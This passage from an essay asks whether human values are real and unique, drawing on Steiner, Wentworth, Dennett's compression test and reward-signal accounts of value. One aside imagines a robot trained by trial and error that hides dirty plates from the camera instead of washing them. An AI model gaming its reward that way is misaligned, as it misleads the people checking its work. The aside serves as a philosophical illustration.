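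Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had proposed a different account, in which a word refers to whatever it was introduced to name, and later speakers inherit that reference through a chain of uses. Whalers who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales, because those were the animals they and earlier speakers had dealt with. On this account, people could be wrong about nearly everything to do with desires and still be talking about something real.

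The same neuroscience could therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose scientists find that the smoker's dentist visits, seat belt use and attempts to quit all depend on one pattern of learned associations spread across his brain. He can't detect the pattern by introspection, its strength varies with his mood, and it contains no ranking of outcomes. A strict follower of Lewis might say this is not a value, because too much of what people say about values is false of it. Lewis, though, allowed a term to refer to something that fits its role imperfectly. A follower of Kripke could say the pattern is what people have been talking about all along.

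Stich decided that finding the correct theory of reference and applying it wouldn't help. Philosophers test such theories on cases like phlogiston, and they need to know what exists before they can say which answers are right. They must also get from a conclusion about the word "desire" to one about desires, a step that Stich and Michael Bishop discuss in an essay reprinted in Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*.

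So no established theory of reference supplies the premise that eliminativists need, or the one that defenders of values need for step 4. This is a limited problem, because two people who agree about what is in the smoker and what it does will expect the same behaviour from him, even if they disagree about whether to call it a value. The imagined pattern is also a good candidate for a value, since a value doesn't have to be consistent or open to introspection.

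The true theory might also contain several candidates for what we call values. Yudkowsky imagines people who had valued the heat of fireplaces and chilli peppers as one thing. A chilli excites some of the same nerve endings as a flame, but without a high temperature. After learning this, they might go on valuing both or lose interest in peppers, and he thinks it would not be obvious which. Neuroscientists might find that one process drives a smoker's behaviour and another produces his considered judgements. Egan's Law requires them to explain both, but it doesn't determine which one should be called "values".

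### Chairs and poisons

Many people doubt that values exist for the simpler reason that values aren't part of physics, but chairs aren't either, and neither is the smoker's cigarette. Some arrangements of particles are chairs because people can sit on them and usually made them for that purpose. The concept has vague edges, since a tree stump with a cushion on it may or may not count, but nobody concludes that chairs don't exist. Arbital gives the even plainer example of someone who says that you aren't wearing socks, only threads woven together in the shape of socks.

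Poisons are a better comparison because nothing is a poison by itself. *Anthropocentric Realism about Values* (Van Norden 2014) points out that nothing is poisonous from the perspective of pure physics, and that the idea makes sense only where there are living things. Breathing pure carbon dioxide is poisonous for people but not for plants, yet it would kill a person whatever he or his culture believes. Van Norden uses the comparison to defend the objectivity of ethical values, which is a much more controversial claim. The comparison works better for what a particular person cares about. Poetry may matter to one woman and not to her brother, just as chocolate can poison a dog and not its owner. In each case there is a fact about the relationship, and people can get it wrong. A man may sincerely believe that he no longer cares about his brother, then discover that he does when a hospital calls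 about him.

These comparisons remove an objection to values, but they aren't evidence that values exist, since unicorns are also absent from physics. We believe in poisons because we can test their effects, and toxicologists can often explain how they work. Carbon monoxide, for example, binds to haemoglobin far more tightly than oxygen does, which stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen. Nobody can yet explain the smoker's concern about his health in this way. Yudkowsky notes that the gap between mind and brain is wider than the gap between heat and motion, and that physicists understood heat long before anyone had any idea how chess-playing could be built from simpler, non-mental steps. But people were right to believe in poisons before they knew about haemoglobin, because they had seen what poisons do. The case for values has to rest on the same kind of evidence, which is what people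 do and how well attributing values to them predicts it.

### Where the principle stops

Egan's Law applies only where the old way of talking has already worked. Wentworth says that new models must reproduce the old ones there, but relativity shows how little this implies about what happens in other cases. Newton's physics adds speeds together, so two trains that approach each other at speeds *u* and *v* close at *u* + *v* as seen from either one. Einstein's formula is (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. For trains at 50 metres per second, the two answers differ by less than the width of an atom per second, so nobody could have worked out from watching trains what happens at much higher speeds. For spaceships that approach each other at half the speed of light each, Newton's answer is *c* and Einstein's is 0.8*c*.

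"He values his health" has predicted the smoker's behavior well with dentists, seat belts and lung scans. Suppose a doctor now offers him a treatment that would give him two hundred more years but end his interest in everyone he knows. Two theories might explain everything he has done equally well but give different answers about whether he would accept, or whether accepting would be a way of caring for his health. We can't use Egan's Law to choose between them, because both fit his past behavior, and the law doesn't guarantee that there is a right answer.

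Some commenters on *Adding Up To Normality* noticed the same limit. One agreed that a passenger who discovers he doesn't understand lift should leave the controls alone if his plane has a good record of flying. But the commenter said that someone who discovers this in the world's first plane should land as soon as possible.

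## Can one person have different values under different models?

Charlie Steiner thinks one person can have different values under different models. In *Humans aren't agents*, he starts with a thermostat, which is so simple that nobody disputes how it works. If people still disagree about what it wants, the disagreement must come from how they describe it.

### A thermostat in a cold house

Suppose a homeowner sets a downstairs thermostat to 20 degrees. Its sensor produces 0.1 volts per degree, and its dial supplies a steady 2.0 volts, which matches the sensor's output at 20 degrees. A switch turns the furnace on when the sensor's voltage is below the dial's and keeps it off otherwise.

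The obvious model is that the thermostat wants the house to be at 20 degrees. On a winter morning, with both floors at 17, this model correctly predicts that the furnace will come on and run until the house is warm. That is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the kitchen will be warm by breakfast.

Now suppose someone blocks the upstairs vents. The ground floor reaches 20 degrees while the upper floor stays at 14, so the average is 17, as it was in the morning. If the thermostat wanted the whole house at 20, as the first model says, it would keep the furnace running or try to unblock the vents, but the furnace goes off. A second model, in which the thermostat wants the air around its sensor to be at 20, predicts both this and what happened on the ordinary morning.

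Then damp gets into the sensor and lowers its output by 0.3 volts. At 20 degrees the sensor now produces only 1.7 volts, so the furnace keeps running until the air reaches 23. The second model wrongly predicts that the furnace will stop at 20, and only someone who treats the thermostat as a circuit would predict 23.

| Situation | "It wants the house at 20" | "It wants the sensor at 20" | "It is a circuit" | The furnace |
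|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents open, both floors at 17 | on | on | on | on |
| Upstairs vents blocked, 20 below and 14 above | on | off | off | off |
| Vents open, damp sensor, both floors at 20 | off | off | on | on |

To cover more situations, we had to mention more of the thermostat's parts and say that it wanted less. We first said it wanted a warm house, then a warm patch of wall, and finally nothing, though we could still say that it wants to send a signal whenever one voltage is below another. Steiner thinks we might as well drop the word "wants" at this point, because it adds nothing to a description of the wiring. He concludes that once we know all the physical facts, it is a mistake to ask which of these things the thermostat really wants. People ask because they confuse properties of their models with properties of the object.

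A defender of the first model could save it by adding a false belief, so that the thermostat wants the whole house at 20 and thinks the upper floor is as warm as the lower one. This version correctly predicts that the furnace goes off when someone blocks the vents. So new situations don't force us to give up a want if we are willing to add beliefs. But the added belief explains nothing else about the thermostat. A woman who thought it was warm upstairs would go up without a jumper and change her mind when she felt the cold, while the thermostat does nothing comparable.

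Bacteria raise the same problem. The interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022) discusses *E. coli*, which people describe as having goals although the working models of it are equations without any goals in them. The bacterium swims straight, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again, tumbling less often when the sugar concentration is rising. "It wants food" predicts roughly where it will end up. But Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. To predict that, a biologist has to know which chemicals its receptors detect.

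### Fruit, Doritos and heroin

Steiner then applies the argument to himself. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If someone offers him Doritos, he eats those instead, so to cover both cases we have to model him as wanting things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin, and to predict that we would have to describe his anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes.

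Steiner thinks the fruit model was a good model of this person in the ancestral environment, but that Doritos are outside its domain of validity, as blocked vents are for the thermostat model. He rejects the conclusion that the person valued tasty food all along and that fruit was just the tastiest food available. In his view, there is no true level of idealization that would reveal a person's real values.

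The steps in this sequence differ, however. Moving from fruit to tasty food changes what he wants but not how much he wants it. Even with heroin, chemistry mainly explains how he came to want it. Once he does, his friends can use that fact to predict that he will borrow money, lie about what it is for, and cross the city to find a dealer. A map of his receptors would be little help with those predictions, so we still need to describe him as wanting heroin even when chemistry explains why he does.

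Covering more situations can also require a model to rely more on what a person wants. A woman who finds the upper floor at 14 degrees looks for the vents, and if they won't open, she carries up an electric heater. A list of her habits, like the smoker's, would be more concrete than "she wants the house warm", but it would predict her behavior in fewer situations.

Steiner is still right that such models eventually fail. He points out in a later essay that people behave like agents only within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. People dying of cold sometimes take off their clothes, possibly because blood rushes back to the skin and makes them feel hot. The description "they want to be warm" would be a poor way to predict this. Descriptions of what a thermostat wants also fail under some conditions, but descriptions of what people want work across a far wider range of situations.

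One of Steiner's readers saw no great problem in values that vary with the environment, such as wanting apples in one and Doritos in another, as long as his preferences were coherent within each environment and about which environment to be in. Someone feeding him could check which environment he was in before choosing the food. Steiner replied that people aren't coherent even within one environment. The reader's proposal builds a person's values out of smaller sets of preferences, but someone still has to infer the smallest sets directly from behavior, where the same difficulty arises.

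Suppose a smoker changes his mind about his evening cigarette between breakfast and dinner. We could say that a craving puts him in a different environment, but if we make a new environment whenever his preferences change, he will be coherent in all of them by definition, and we will only have listed his choices.

Steiner concludes that programmers can't just tell a computer to assume that people are agents and infer their values. The computer has to learn to tell stories about people that include beliefs and desires, and it may have to learn from people how to tell them. *The AI is the model* adds that these stories have to include a person's surroundings. Steiner can't want to go to the gym in a model that has no gyms, or as he puts it, "abstraction is contagious". He compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own modelled world. A tick's world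 consists largely of warm mammals, which it detects by smell and heat, and things to climb. The smoker's world contains dentists, balconies and a daughter, and a model without daughters couldn't represent what he would do for his daughter.

### Steiner and Wentworth

In 2020 Steiner and Wentworth debated this in the comments on an essay by Wentworth about how a machine could serve a person's values when the two understand the world in different terms. Steiner suggested that the problem was easier with real people than in Wentworth's simplified version, because real people have no unique set of true values for the machine to find. We can only ask it to model people in a way we approve of and to satisfy the values in that model.

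Wentworth replied that a person may use several levels of abstraction without having several models of the world. The smoker, for example, thinks about his lungs and about his household budget, but both belong to one model of the world. Steiner answered that he meant the abstractions someone can use to describe a person, such as a neuroscientist's circuits or a friend's list of beliefs and desires, rather than the abstractions that person uses. Even a person with one perfectly orderly model of the world could be described from outside in all these ways.

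Steiner also explained why people can't settle the matter by looking inward. He imagined an agent whose mind was separate from the physical world, and which could define its values as whatever its mind specified. A person instead has to identify his values by how they affect his behavior, so the answer depends on how someone divides the world into "his behavior" and everything else.

Wentworth agreed that human values make no sense at the level of atoms, and that we can model the same physical person as wanting different things at different levels. But he denied that "human values" therefore lacks a unique referent. He imagined writing a utility function into a robot. Suppose the function counts clean plates. One engineer studying the robot's circuits might say it was trying to keep a voltage steady, and another might say one of its subsystems wanted a full battery. But when Wentworth talks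 about "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot", his meaning is clear, because the phrase belongs to his own model of the world, which fixes the level of abstraction.

He also thought that a person's values probably leave some options unranked. Suppose the smoker prefers quitting to carrying on but can't say how either compares with moving to the coast. Three complete rankings are consistent with this, with the move first, second or last. None of them is his ranking, but there is still a single fact about what he prefers, which is that he prefers quitting to carrying on, as all three rankings do. So a person might have unique values even if no unique utility function represented them.

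The robot shows that Steiner can't conclude, just because there are many ways to interpret a system, that there is no fact about which one we mean. But unlike people, the robot has a purpose that someone wrote down and a separate part of its program that scores outcomes. The second difference matters more, because archaeologists who dug up the robot and knew nothing about its maker might still find the scoring part by altering it and watching the robot start to break plates.

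Suppose instead that the maker had trained the robot by trial and error, keeping whatever changes led to cleaner plates on camera. It might have learned to wash plates, or to hide dirty ones where the camera couldn't see them. The maker would know what he had wanted, but his phrase would have no hard-coded utility function to refer to. People are more like this second robot. As Steiner says, nobody's values are written in Fortran on the inside of their skull. Wentworth's example therefore answers a bad argument against unique values, but it doesn't show that people have them.

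### Are values like approximations of pi?

In the same exchange, Steiner compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. Three is easy to remember, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is more accurate still. If we calculate the Earth's circumference from its diameter of 12,742 kilometres, they give errors of about 1,800 kilometres, 16 kilometres and 3.4 metres. None of them is the true rational approximation of pi, because the best choice depends on how much simplicity we will give up for precision. Steiner thinks human values are similar but involve a huge number of such trade-offs instead of one.

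But pi is an exact number. If values were like pi, each person would have an exact set of values that our models only approximated, and Steiner denies this. He can reply that he was comparing values to the fractions that approximate pi, and that pi itself corresponds to the person, or to everything the person would do in any situation. There is an exact fact about what the person would do, but no description of what they want captures all of it, just as no fraction equals pi.

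On this reading the comparison is consistent with his view, but it makes the problem look too easy. Once we limit the size of the denominator, there is always a single best fraction for pi. If the limit is 10, for example, it is 22/7. Two fractions can never tie, because pi would have to be halfway between them, which would make it a fraction too. But deciding how simple a model of the smoker should be doesn't leave us with a single best model. His wife's model may be better at predicting visits to the dentist, while his doctor's is better at predicting cigarettes, and there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of error against the other.

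A coastline is a better comparison. According to a common estimate, the coast of Britain is about 2,800 kilometres long if we measure it in steps of 100 kilometres, and about 3,400 if we use steps of 50. Shorter steps follow more of the bays, so the total keeps growing, and there is no exact length that these figures approximate. But Britain still has a coast, and surveyors who use the same steps get similar answers.

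### What could fix the level for a person?

Wentworth's phrase about the robot worked because it specified a level of abstraction. For a person, something else would have to specify the level, and one candidate is the person's model of himself. The LessWrong user steven0461 remarked that a simple robot doesn't care what it "actually wants" because it lacks the additional structure that makes people care what they want. The smoker thinks of himself in terms of his health, his daughter and his cigarettes, not his neurons, so it seems reasonable to describe him at that level when we ask what he values.

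But people have more than one model of themselves. The smoker may see himself as a careful man when he talks to his doctor and as a man who enjoys life when he is on the balcony. Steiner says that he uses several models of himself, all of them vague and fallible. He adds that people don't have a separate part that introspects, like "some kind of orb inside our skulls", so an observer looking for the self-model has to choose how to divide up the mind. A commenter replied that the brain must have some way of weighing these models against each other, and that researchers could study that process and then decide whether they approved of it. Even if they succeeded, the smoker's self-model could be wrong about him. We can more plausibly use it to work out what kind of thing to look for than to learn what he values.

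Another candidate is the concept the speaker has in mind. When the smoker's wife talks about his values, she means things like honesty and family, so a chemist who listed the smoker's receptors would have misunderstood her. Wentworth seems to have meant this, since he said a concept in his own model fixed the level for the robot. Steiner later objected, in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022), that people have many concepts they call "human values". These concepts belong to different ways of talking about people and may even form a continuum.

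*Don't use the phrase "human values"* similarly objects that the phrase can refer to one person's preferences or to most people's, and that it doesn't distinguish what people prefer now from what they would prefer after reflection. The smoker's wife may not have noticed which of these she means.

Wentworth answered this complaint in *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*. He uses the term partly because he wants to discuss how to give a machine any values at all, and a more specific term would start arguments about which values it should have. He also uses it as a placeholder for something he can't yet define. This doesn't contradict what he said in 2020, since people can refer to something without knowing what it is, as whalers did with whales. But a placeholder is much less informative than "the utility function I hard-coded".

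*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests that some of these concepts are better than others, and that a concept is more natural if more of the efficient ways of learning about the world would arrive at it. The most natural concept of human values might then be a minimal one that contains only what the acceptable versions have in common. The essay presents this idea tentatively. One reader asked what anyone could use such a minimal concept for, and the reply was that a powerful machine could safely optimize it, with no argument given.

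The smoker's wife, doctor and daughter disagree about whether he should have cigarettes in the nursing home's garden, though they may all agree that he loved his family and hated being told what to do. If we keep only what they agree on, we may get a unique description of his values, but his wife can't use it to decide what to do about the cigarettes.

It is also possible that nothing fixes the level. Steiner accepts this, and concludes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that researchers should work out how machines can learn values without assuming that people have true ones. He challenges anyone still looking for true values to say exactly how their method models people, justify that choice, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Some levels can still be better than others for a given purpose. The wife is trying to act on her husband's behalf, so she has good reasons to describe him in terms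 of what he cared about rather than the state of his receptors. Someone with a different purpose might reasonably describe him differently.

### Level-relative, not unique, unreal

Steiner's arguments can seem to support three claims: that values are relative to a level of abstraction, that they are not unique, and that they are unreal. The first claim does not imply the second, nor does the second imply the third.

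Temperature is relative to a level of description, because a gas has a temperature and a single molecule in it doesn't. But a gas at equilibrium has only one temperature. Similarly, values might appear only when we describe people in terms of beliefs and desires, and still have only one correct description at that level. The thermostat and heroin examples support the claim that values are level-relative, which Wentworth accepted.

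To show that values are not unique, Steiner needs two equally good models that ascribe different values to the same person. The fruit example doesn't provide them, because "he wants fruit" and "he wants tasty food" make the same predictions in an orchard, but the first predicts worse when there are Doritos in the kitchen. Better examples come from the decisions involved in inferring a person's values, such as what to do when he says different things at different times, or how to extend his preferences to new situations. One reader objected that these decisions make a good model hard to find but don't show that none exists. Steiner answered that he was mainly arguing against people who assume that a person has a utility function and then judge a machine by it.

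He also borrows Scott Alexander's image of train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for a while and then go to different places. While the lines run together, it makes no difference which one a passenger says he is following. Similarly, "he cares about his health" and "he doesn't want to frighten his daughter" both predict that the smoker will go to the dentist and wear a seat belt. Their predictions can differ if he gets an illness that he could hide from her. What he would do then is evidence about which description is better, though it might vary from day to day. Choosing between two models is harder when they predict all the same behavior but attribute different wants to him, and there is a formal proof that behavior alone can't rule this out.

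Values may be real even if they are not unique. A coast is real even though its length depends on the scale of measurement. Steiner calls the thermostat's wants "a convenient fiction", which is fair because they stop being useful as soon as someone blocks a vent. The same description would be misleading for the woman with the electric heater. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a computer generates a video of a strange object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still recognize the object when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot on it will persist, and discover a scratch they hadn't noticed.

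Someone could show that the woman's desire for a warm house is unreal only by showing that it predicts her behavior no better than a list of what she has already done. Blocking the vents tests this, and she passes the test, unlike the thermostat.

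## What would make values a real pattern?

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an exact way to compare a description such as "she wants the house warm" with a list of what someone has done. His test measures how much shorter the description is than the list. He was asking whether beliefs are real, but the test works just as well for desires and values.

### The intentional stance

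Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means assuming that a thing will do what it was designed to do. With the design stance, we can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing about its springs. With the intentional stance, we can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, because he sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and then the chemicals from nerve to nerve.

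Dennett applies all three stances to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of squares, each on or off, that changes in steps. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But players soon notice groups of squares that seem to travel, such as the glider, a group of five that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Although the squares never move, players can predict the grid much faster by treating gliders as moving objects.

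Gliders and similar groups can in principle serve as the parts of a computer, so a large enough grid could play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the Game of Life, put the size of one such machine at about ten trillion squares. Someone could predict its next move by calculating every square through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by treating the grid as a chess player and looking for a good move. A person can use the second method, but it is risky because the program may play badly, or stray squares may drift in and break the machine. It is also imprecise. Dennett, who calls this method the intentional stance, says that in chess it usually rules out only about nine legal moves in ten.

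Dennett argues that a desire can be a cause even if it exists only as a pattern. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The colour of the letters will matter less than whether passers-by understand them. To predict the size of the crowd, the owner has to think about what people will believe when they see the sign. If changing those beliefs reliably changes the size of the crowd, Dennett sees no reason to deny that the beliefs are causes.

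### Tea on 950 mornings

Dennett introduces his test with pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white to form five black bars, with some random errors added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are only a few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that using the rule saves no bits, even though the same program printed all the pictures.

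On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description has to include everything the receiver needs. Naming the noisiest picture "F" and sending that single letter is not enough, because the receiver would also need to know which picture "F" refers to. Giving every possible picture its own name would require names 900 bits long.

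Now take a record of what a woman drank on 1,000 mornings, with tea on 950 of them and coffee on 50. The raw list costs 1,000 bits. The model "she prefers tea, and has it 95% of the time" allows a shorter code, because an efficient code spends few bits on common events and more on rare ones. An event with probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about 0.074 for a tea morning and 4.32 for a coffee morning. (A fraction of a bit makes sense because the code handles many mornings together.) The whole record costs

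950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 ≈ 286 bits.

The receiver also needs the model. The number of coffee mornings takes about 10 bits, and the instructions for reading the code take some more, but the saving is still roughly 700 bits. If she had drunk tea on 500 mornings and coffee on the other 500, in no particular order, there would have been no saving.

The pattern in what she drinks is real, but that doesn't make it a preference. A bent coin that lands heads 950 times in 1,000 produces a record that compresses just as well, and nobody thinks the coin wants to land heads. Dennett looks for more than regularity. He borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's description of intentional action, "an order which is there", and finds this order in how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. If the woman prefers tea, she should buy more when the tin is empty, but stay at home if she believes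 there is another tin in the cupboard. Her preference then shortens the records of her shopping and conversations as well as her breakfasts, while the coin's bend only helps describe its tosses.

### What the sleep record adds

Suppose the woman also has a watch that records her sleep, and she drank coffee only after short nights. She had 60 short nights and drank coffee after 50 of them. For someone who already has the sleep record, the mornings after a good night need no bits, because she always drank tea. The other 60 need about 0.65 bits each, so her drinks take 39 bits instead of 286, plus a little more for the longer model.

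The sleep record itself takes about 327 bits, however, so sending it just to describe her drinks would be a waste. Sending it is worthwhile if the receiver wants both records, because they take 366 bits together, compared with 614 separately.

The new model also suggests that she may care about being alert, and drink tea when she already is, whereas the old one implied that she cares about tea. The figures alone don't establish this, since a woman who finds coffee comforting when she is tired would produce the same record. But the two explanations predict different choices if there is only decaffeinated coffee in the house after a bad night, or if she has slept well and faces a long drive.

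Dennett imagines a similar dispute between two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for frequent errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting rich too, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thinks they have made different trade-offs between effort and accuracy, as engineers do when they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's. "She prefers tea" therefore remains a real pattern after someone notices the short nights, and a guest who wants to bring her a present could rely on it.

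### Two real patterns that disagree

In that example, one model improves on the other. Choosing is harder when each model is right in some cases where the other is wrong. Suppose instead that the woman had 50 short nights and that her sister, who likes coffee, was staying with her on 50 mornings. On 30 mornings she had had a short night and her sister was there, and she always drank coffee. On 20 she had had a short night but was alone, and on another 20 she had slept well and her sister was there. She drank coffee on 10 mornings in each group of 20, and tea on the remaining 930 mornings.

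One of her friends says she wants to be alert, and predicts coffee after a short night. Another says she wants to share a pot with her sister, and predicts coffee during her sister's visits. Each model shortens the record of her drinks from 286 bits to about 116, if the dates of the short nights are given for the first model and the dates of the visits for the second. The friends make the same prediction on 960 mornings. They disagree on the other 40, and each is right on 20 of them. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, although the friends attribute different values to her.

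Dennett accepts this result, even when the disagreement matters much more. He imagines that Jones and Brown each interpret a woman, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires are broadly similar and about equally reliable, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his failed prediction as the kind of error he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in a person's behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which gives the person's real beliefs.

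Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is as good as any other. If someone defends a failed prediction by saying that an earlier fantasy made Ella mistake the bullets for chocolates in foil, the explanation soon becomes longer than the facts it was supposed to summarize. Dennett also grants that examining Ella closely enough in her last moments would reveal evidence for Brown's prediction. But that would mean moving to the design or physical stance, and both men had given up that detail for a model they could use.

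The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such differences were harmless. Air can be 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett rejects the comparison because people who use the two scales never have to bet against each other, while Jones and Brown do. Jones and Brown also work at the same level of abstraction, unlike the models in Steiner's thermostat example, so if Dennett is right, choosing a level isn't enough to give a person a unique set of values.

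The two friends' explanations of the coffee record could be combined, a possibility Dennett doesn't discuss. A third friend could say that the woman values both alertness and her sister's company, and that she is certain to drink coffee when both reasons apply and as likely as not when only one does. Given both sets of dates, this model describes the drinks in 40 bits, fewer than either rival. People often settle arguments about motives this way. The combined model doesn't identify what moved her on any particular uncertain morning, and merging two full accounts of a life might produce something too complicated to use. But Dennett needs cases that neither a merger nor further evidence would resolve, and he argues only that such cases are possible.

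### Fodor's objection

Realists such as Jerry Fodor think Dennett leaves out what makes the pattern matter. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern people dimly see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Fodor thought these structures were something like sentences in an inner language. Errors and distractions blur their effect on behaviour, much as random errors blurred the printed bars, even though the program behind the pictures specified perfect ones. On this view, someone who could read the coffee drinker's inner sentences would find out whether she wanted to be alert, to please her sister, or both, which would settle the friends' argument.

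This fits how people normally think about motives. The woman's friends think there is a fact about why she made coffee this morning, even if they never learn it. But a clear pattern can emerge without a clear original. Dennett printed a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions, which gave the bars blurred edges. He then had a computer repeatedly choose small groups of dots at random and recolour each group to match its majority. After many rounds, the bars had fairly sharp edges, although he had not instructed the computer to produce them.

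Dennett and Paul Churchland both suspect that language makes beliefs seem more precise than they are. Words are separate and definite, so a person who reports "I wanted to please my sister" may make the motive sound much sharper than whatever led to the coffee. Brain research could then settle whether Fodor's sentences exist, just as close inspection can tell the two sets of pictures apart, because edges in the second set more often fall at the ninth or eleventh dot instead of the tenth. Dennett thinks Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence. He says the same of Churchland's prediction that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs, because a description of every neuron might be barely shorter than a list of the facts.

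If there are no such sentences, a belief or desire might be more like a centre of gravity, which has an exact position but isn't a part of the object. Dennett admits that exactness isn't enough. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, is just as exact but useless. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to describe real forces. By that standard, we should take values seriously only if they help to describe something besides themselves.

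### Reward as evidence about values

For Dennett, the data are what people do and say. In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a similar test that instead uses *reward signals*, brain signals that strengthen or weaken whatever led to them.

In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell asked how people learn about their own values. People say things like "I thought I wanted that job, but I hated it", which sounds like correcting a mistaken belief. But no one can work out what to care about from facts about the world alone, so it is unclear what evidence could support such a correction. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that the brain treats reward as the evidence.

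They describe a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it, so he concludes that he values it. Then someone tells him that he is eating ant larvae. He feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Someone else tells him that the larvae are healthy to eat, and he raises his estimate without feeling anything new, because he already believes that he values health. Finally he reflects that insects automatically disgust people. That accounts for much of his disgust, so he treats the disgust as weaker evidence about what he values and raises his estimate again.

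Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. If the pavement is wet, it may have rained or a sprinkler may have been on. Someone who learns that the sprinkler was on should become less confident that it rained.

People could reason this way without having any values. One of the two imagined a machine in a similar position, whose builders made it believe it lived in the Game of Life but connected it to a webcam. It would keep looking for gliders that weren't there.

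According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a person's values exist to the extent that the reward signals in the person's brain "can be compactly represented as generated by some consistent valuation". Suppose someone had a list of every reward signal the smoker received in a year. Instead of storing each signal separately, they could store what happened to him and a short account of how much he values nicotine, his daughter and his health, then calculate roughly what the signals must have been. If this took much less space than the full list, he would have values in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this is an empirical claim. If the signals don't compress in this way, they write, the sceptic "would be entirely correct". They report no measurements, so the essay doesn't show that people have values.

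One reader took the essay to mean that people invent values afterwards to explain their behaviour. The reply was that values summarize rewards, not behaviour, and that a person's estimates of his values guide his decisions. In the essay, the smoker who thinks about quitting weighs outcomes using his best guesses about what he values and about the risk of cancer. Someone could therefore act against his values because he is wrong about them, which would be hard to explain if values only summarized his behaviour.

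### Changed values and faulty signals

The same test helps distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. Suppose the tea drinker had tea on the first 500 mornings and coffee on the last 500. A single fixed preference would save no bits, but "she preferred tea until morning 500 and coffee after that" takes only about 10 bits for the date, plus the bits for the model. We can then reasonably say that her preference changed. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to rewards. Ageing and pregnancy can change what a person finds rewarding for years, and two valuations, one before and one after, may then describe the reward signals better than one.

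They contrast this with someone who thinks he wants power, then finds that he feels squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. If he would always have felt that way, his values haven't changed and he was wrong about them. But a record of his actual rewards can't show by itself whether he would have, because that depends on signals he would have received in situations that never arose. Answering the question also requires trusting the model's predictions about those situations.

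Another reader raised the case of rats that dislike salt until experimenters deprive them of it, and then find it rewarding. It seems better to say that the rats valued a balanced body all along than that their values changed. The reply was that the test already allows for this, because it counts a change only if two valuations describe the signals better than one. As with the woman who drank coffee after short nights, an apparent change of preference may turn out to be a constant preference once someone knows the body's condition.

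Some signals may also be faulty. If the left half of a television turns blue in the middle of a film, viewers blame the television, because they know that screens fail in this way. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell think a drug rush is poor evidence that a person's values have suddenly changed, because people know that drugs interfere with reward signals.

### Who decides what counts as a fault?

A reader of their earlier essay doubted that anyone could tell a fault from a value. Suppose a woman loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her reward signals, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both accounts fit every signal she has ever received. The reader thought people often disagree in this way, for example about an experience machine that would give them a wonderful imaginary life. Some are horrified because they care about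 the real world, while others don't object as long as they wouldn't know the life was imaginary. Engineers can check a television's wiring for faults, but if values exist only as a pattern in the reward signals, there is nothing besides those signals to check.

The reply was that many useful quantities remain slightly uncertain no matter what anyone observes. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the speeds of the molecules vary. Someone who knew the speed of every molecule still couldn't calculate the temperature exactly, because a slightly different temperature could have produced the same speeds. Similarly, two people who receive similar rewards might reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions.

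This answers anyone who thinks a quantity is meaningless unless evidence can fix it completely. But the uncertainty about temperature is tiny, less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air, while the uncertainty about the experience machine covers the whole question of whether to get in. The reader conceded that people may choose how to interpret their signals partly because of what they value, so the choice itself may depend on past rewards. Even so, two people with similar signals could disagree about what they value with no evidence to settle it, as Jones and Brown did about Ella.

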